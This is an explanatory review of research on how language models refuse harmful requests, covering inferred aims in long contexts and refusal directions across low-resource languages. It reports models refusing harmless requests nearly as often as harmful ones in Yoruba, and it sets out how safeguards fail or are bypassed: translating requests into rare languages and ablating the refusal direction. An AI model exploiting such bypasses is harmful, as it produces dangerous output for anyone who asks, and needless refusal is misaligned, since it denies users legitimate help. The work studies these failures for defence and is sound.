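In the agent tests with padding, the task stated the harmful aim. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared how 15 models responded to harmful aims stated in one place and to harmful aims that had to be inferred from information scattered through the text, in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They counted a response as safe unless it fully served the harmful aim, so an incomplete answer counted as safe even if the model did not refuse. The table shows three of the newest models they tested and averages the results for inferred aims over three levels of difficulty.

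| Model | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no added text | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

When models had to infer the aim, the average share of safe responses fell from 100 to 55 percent, even without added text. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 13 percentage points. A few models gave more safe responses with longer texts, perhaps because they more often failed to find all the information, and such failures would also count as safe.

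The models were able to infer such aims. With harmless aims presented in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reached the right conclusion 95 to 100 percent of the time, even at 64,000 tokens. With harmful aims at that length, only 40 to 53 percent of its responses were safe. The models seem to have difficulty recognizing that the inferred aim is harmful, or acting on that recognition.

GPT-oss-120b responded safely more often when it reasoned more before answering. At 64,000 tokens, its share of safe responses rose from 12 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 40 percent at the middle one and 63 percent at the highest. Fu and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the model put the information together without recognizing the harm in 73 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent at the highest. These results support their explanation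 but don't prove it, because written reasoning may not reflect everything that determines an answer.

The results could mean that the refusal mechanism still works but receives no signal that the inferred aim is harmful (a delivery failure), or that it receives the signal but is outweighed by the instruction to answer. The experiment measured only responses, so it can't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test this by measuring the refusal direction, an internal signal linked to refusal, after a model has inferred the aim but before it begins its answer.

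## Measurements of refusal in unfamiliar languages

Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language that is rare in their training data. Translation changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so it can test whether a mechanism still works on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have counted refusals and have also measured and altered the refusal direction.

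### What a refusal direction measures

To find this direction, researchers record a model's internal vectors on harmful and harmless requests, then subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average vector on harmful requests − average vector on harmless requests

Suppose each vector contains two numbers, and the vectors average (6, 3) on harmful requests and (2, 3) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages is (4, 0), so only the first number distinguishes the two kinds of request. A request's score is how far its vector extends in the direction of that difference, which here is the first number.

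The difference is only a correlation, since harmful and harmless requests may also differ in topic or style. To test whether the direction causes refusal, researchers change the score and observe the response. If removing the direction from a model's vectors makes the model refuse less, its refusals depended on that direction. If adding the direction makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, the direction is enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in English in 2024.

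### Transfer across fourteen languages

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues translated harmful English requests into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction computed from English requests made models answer more of the harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. In languages where the models had reliably refused harmful requests, they answered about 90 percent or more of them after the removal. Refusals in all these languages therefore depend on a largely shared signal.

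Even so, the unaltered models refused more often in some languages than in others, and they answered most harmful requests in Yoruba, a West African language. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap too much in such languages. In the example above, harmful requests in another language might score 3 on average and harmless ones 2.5. The refusal mechanism would be the same but would receive almost no signal that a request was harmful.

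They measured the overlap with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be the average distance to requests of the same kind and b the average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

averaged over all requests. It is near 1 if the two kinds form tight, distant clusters and near 0 if they overlap.

| Model | Answered, English | Answered, German | Answered, Yoruba | Separation, English | Separation, German | Separation, Yoruba |
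|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

English has the highest separation score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. But in two of them, Yoruba scores higher than German, although the models answered far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues say that the harmful Yoruba requests lie close together, which raises the score even if they aren't far from the harmless ones. If they are right, the score is weak evidence for their explanation.

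### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that experiment with very little training data, so its results might have been unusual. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the measurements on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and added three languages.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
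| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In this model, separation rises with refusal across the languages, except that Bashkir and Tajik are out of order. This supports the weak-signal explanation better than the earlier scores do, though five languages are a small sample.

Adding the English direction lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered to about 1 percent in Belarusian, but only to 41 percent in Bashkir and 43 percent in Tajik. The drop in percentage points was largest in Bashkir and Tajik, because the model had originally answered so many requests in those languages. Relative to the original share, the drop was 96 percent in Belarusian and 53 percent in the other two. In the earlier experiment, adding the English direction to Gemma 2 also halved the share of Yoruba requests it answered, from 58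 to 28 percent.

Removing the direction is harder to interpret, because a model that already answers 92 percent of harmful requests can't answer many more. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by calculating

(share answered after − share answered before) / (1 − share answered before)

For example, removing the English direction raised the share of Bashkir requests answered from 87.9 to 97.7 percent. That is 9.8 of a possible 12.1 points, or 0.81. The next table gives the corrected figure for every combination, with rows for the language that supplied the direction and columns for the language of the requests.

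| Direction from | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The top row shows that the few refusals left in Bashkir and Tajik mostly depend on the English direction. Without the correction, this effect would look negligible.

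Ivanova concludes that the directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This conclusion fits Bashkir better than Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of Belarusian requests that were answered from 24.7 to 71.9 percent, a corrected effect of 0.63. The Belarusian direction had a slightly smaller effect on Tajik, and Ivanova counts that as a success.

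The correction also magnifies noise when the model refused few requests before the direction was removed, because it divides by the share refused. With the Belarusian direction removed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share answered in Bashkir runs from 86.9 to 92.1 percent, so the corrected effect could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35. Negative values mean the model answered fewer requests after the removal, and the small divisor makes these drops look extreme.

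A direction may also be weak partly because it was computed from few examples. Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model tended to refuse in that language, so if a model answers 92 percent of harmful requests, there are few left to average.

### Translation, judging and the choice of model

Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the target languages, translated the requests with Google's software and checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. The check was weakest for Bashkir. If a translation garbles a harmful request, the model may answer because the request is no longer harmful.

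An automatic judge, WildGuard, then classified each response as a refusal or as compliance. Any response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, even if it is useless. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24 percent of harmful requests, but the measured rate of successful attacks was 16 percent.

The choice of judge can also affect the measured refusal rate. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used the Yoruba requests from Wang and colleagues with a different judge. Gemma 2 9B refused 66.6 percent of them, while the original figures imply 43.4 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results differed by about 4 percentage points. When people checked 600 of the second judge's labels, they agreed with 92.5 percent, and the judge more often mistook other responses for refusals than the reverse. Errors of this size couldn't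 produce the gap between 4.9 percent in English and 92.0 percent in Tajik, but they could change the ranking of languages with similar results.

Researchers also need to compare a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its rate on harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8 percent of harmless ones, so most of its refusals in Yoruba had little to do with harm. In Amharic, it refused 4.4 percent of harmful requests and 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

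Ivanova tested only one model, and refusal rates vary widely between models. Across six languages with little training data, Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3 percent of harmful requests on average, while Qwen2.5 7B refused 28.8 percent. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports average attack success rates in low-resource languages ranging from 1.16 to 37.22 percent across open models. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, also reports lower refusal rates in those languages, at 35 to 55 percent compared with about 90 percent in English. The measurements of internal signals come from open models of at most about 30 billion parameters, mostly released in 2024, so they may not describe today's leading models.

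### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that detecting harm and refusing are separate steps in three models, all tested in English. At the last token of a request, a model's internal activations for harmful requests it answered resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the end of the whole input, after the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests.

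Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. Adding either to harmless requests could make a model refuse. To tell the two apart, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical start to a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good causal evidence for two distinct signals, because both interventions could cause refusal but they had different effects on the answer.

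Aziz and colleagues looked for the first signal in 23 languages. The three models they tested refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9 percent in low-resource ones. A direction computed from ten high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most languages, including many where the models rarely refused.

However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 4, and in some language harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones −1. The averages are 4 points apart, as they are in English (6 and 2), but both are 3 points lower, so the model answers most harmful requests. Lowering the threshold for that language would fix this, but would not fix overlap between harmful and harmless scores.

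Aziz and colleagues set a new threshold for each low-resource language from 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. They added the direction when a request scored above the threshold and removed it otherwise. The refusal rate rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent for harmful requests, but only from 9.9 to 12.7 percent for harmless ones. They conclude that many of the failures occur because the models don't act on a signal that is present.

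Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, dispute how much that signal shows. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from an unrelated collection of everyday instructions, so a classifier could tell them from the harmful ones partly by style. Balani and Panda repeated the comparison with harmless requests that sound harmful, such as asking how to kill the lights in a room. They trained classifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's internal values for English requests and tested them on translations. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

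| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With the harder comparison, the classifier was barely better than guessing in Amharic. A second model gave similar results.

Poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole drop in separation. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally close to the original when translated back into English, but separation fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Languages whose words the model splits into more tokens also tended to lose more separation. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't distinguish the effect of this splitting from that of scarce training data.

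Their result is a serious objection to the claim that the models still register harm in these languages. However, they measured the internal values at the end of the whole input, a position that mainly carries the refusal signal, according to Zhao and colleagues. A clear harm signal could therefore exist earlier in the input without reaching that position.

### Poor input or a partly shared mechanism

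Ivanova's results have two possible explanations. The model may have one refusal mechanism for all languages, which receives too weak a signal in some of them. Or the languages may share only part of the mechanism, and some of the steps that turn the signal into a refusal work differently or are missing.

The first reading explains why removing the English direction eliminated most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. But those refusals covered only about a tenth of the harmful requests, and the other requests might not engage the same mechanism even if the signal were stronger. Adding the direction tests this more directly, and the model still answered more than 40 percent of the harmful requests. The first reading can explain that if those requests needed a larger addition. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B needed more of the direction to reach its highest refusal rate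 in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

The internal measurements are also inconclusive. At layer 30, where Ivanova measured the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. This favors the second reading, since a shared step might not use a signal that appears at a different depth. The separation scores also come from layer 30, so they may understate how well the model distinguishes harmful requests in these languages.

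Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar division in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They compared harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones, so style is a less likely explanation for the signal. In a middle layer, the harm directions for English and five Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

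The later steps looked less alike across languages. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many "experts", which are separate MLPs. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most strongly with whether a request was harmful. The overlap between the English list and the others averaged 0.43 in the middle layer but 0.03 in the last, which is about what chance would produce. They suggest this may explain why the model refuses in one language but not in another. However, components with little overlap can do the same job, as in the Pythia circuits, and Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether one language's experts work for another.

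The most direct evidence on the two readings comes from the requests that Aziz and colleagues' models still answered after the intervention. In Gemma 2, the classifier had mistaken almost all of these for harmless. When it classified a request as harmful and added the direction, the model nearly always refused, as the first reading predicts.

Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B still answered about a quarter of all harmful requests despite the added direction. For Qwen in Amharic, the figure was 52 percent. The amount added was large enough to move a typical harmless score in a high-resource language into the harmful range, so a weak signal is a less convincing explanation for these failures. A partly shared mechanism is therefore more plausible in these two models than in Gemma 2. Ivanova's model is a larger version of the same Qwen model, so a partly shared mechanism is somewhat more likely for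 Bashkir and Tajik too.
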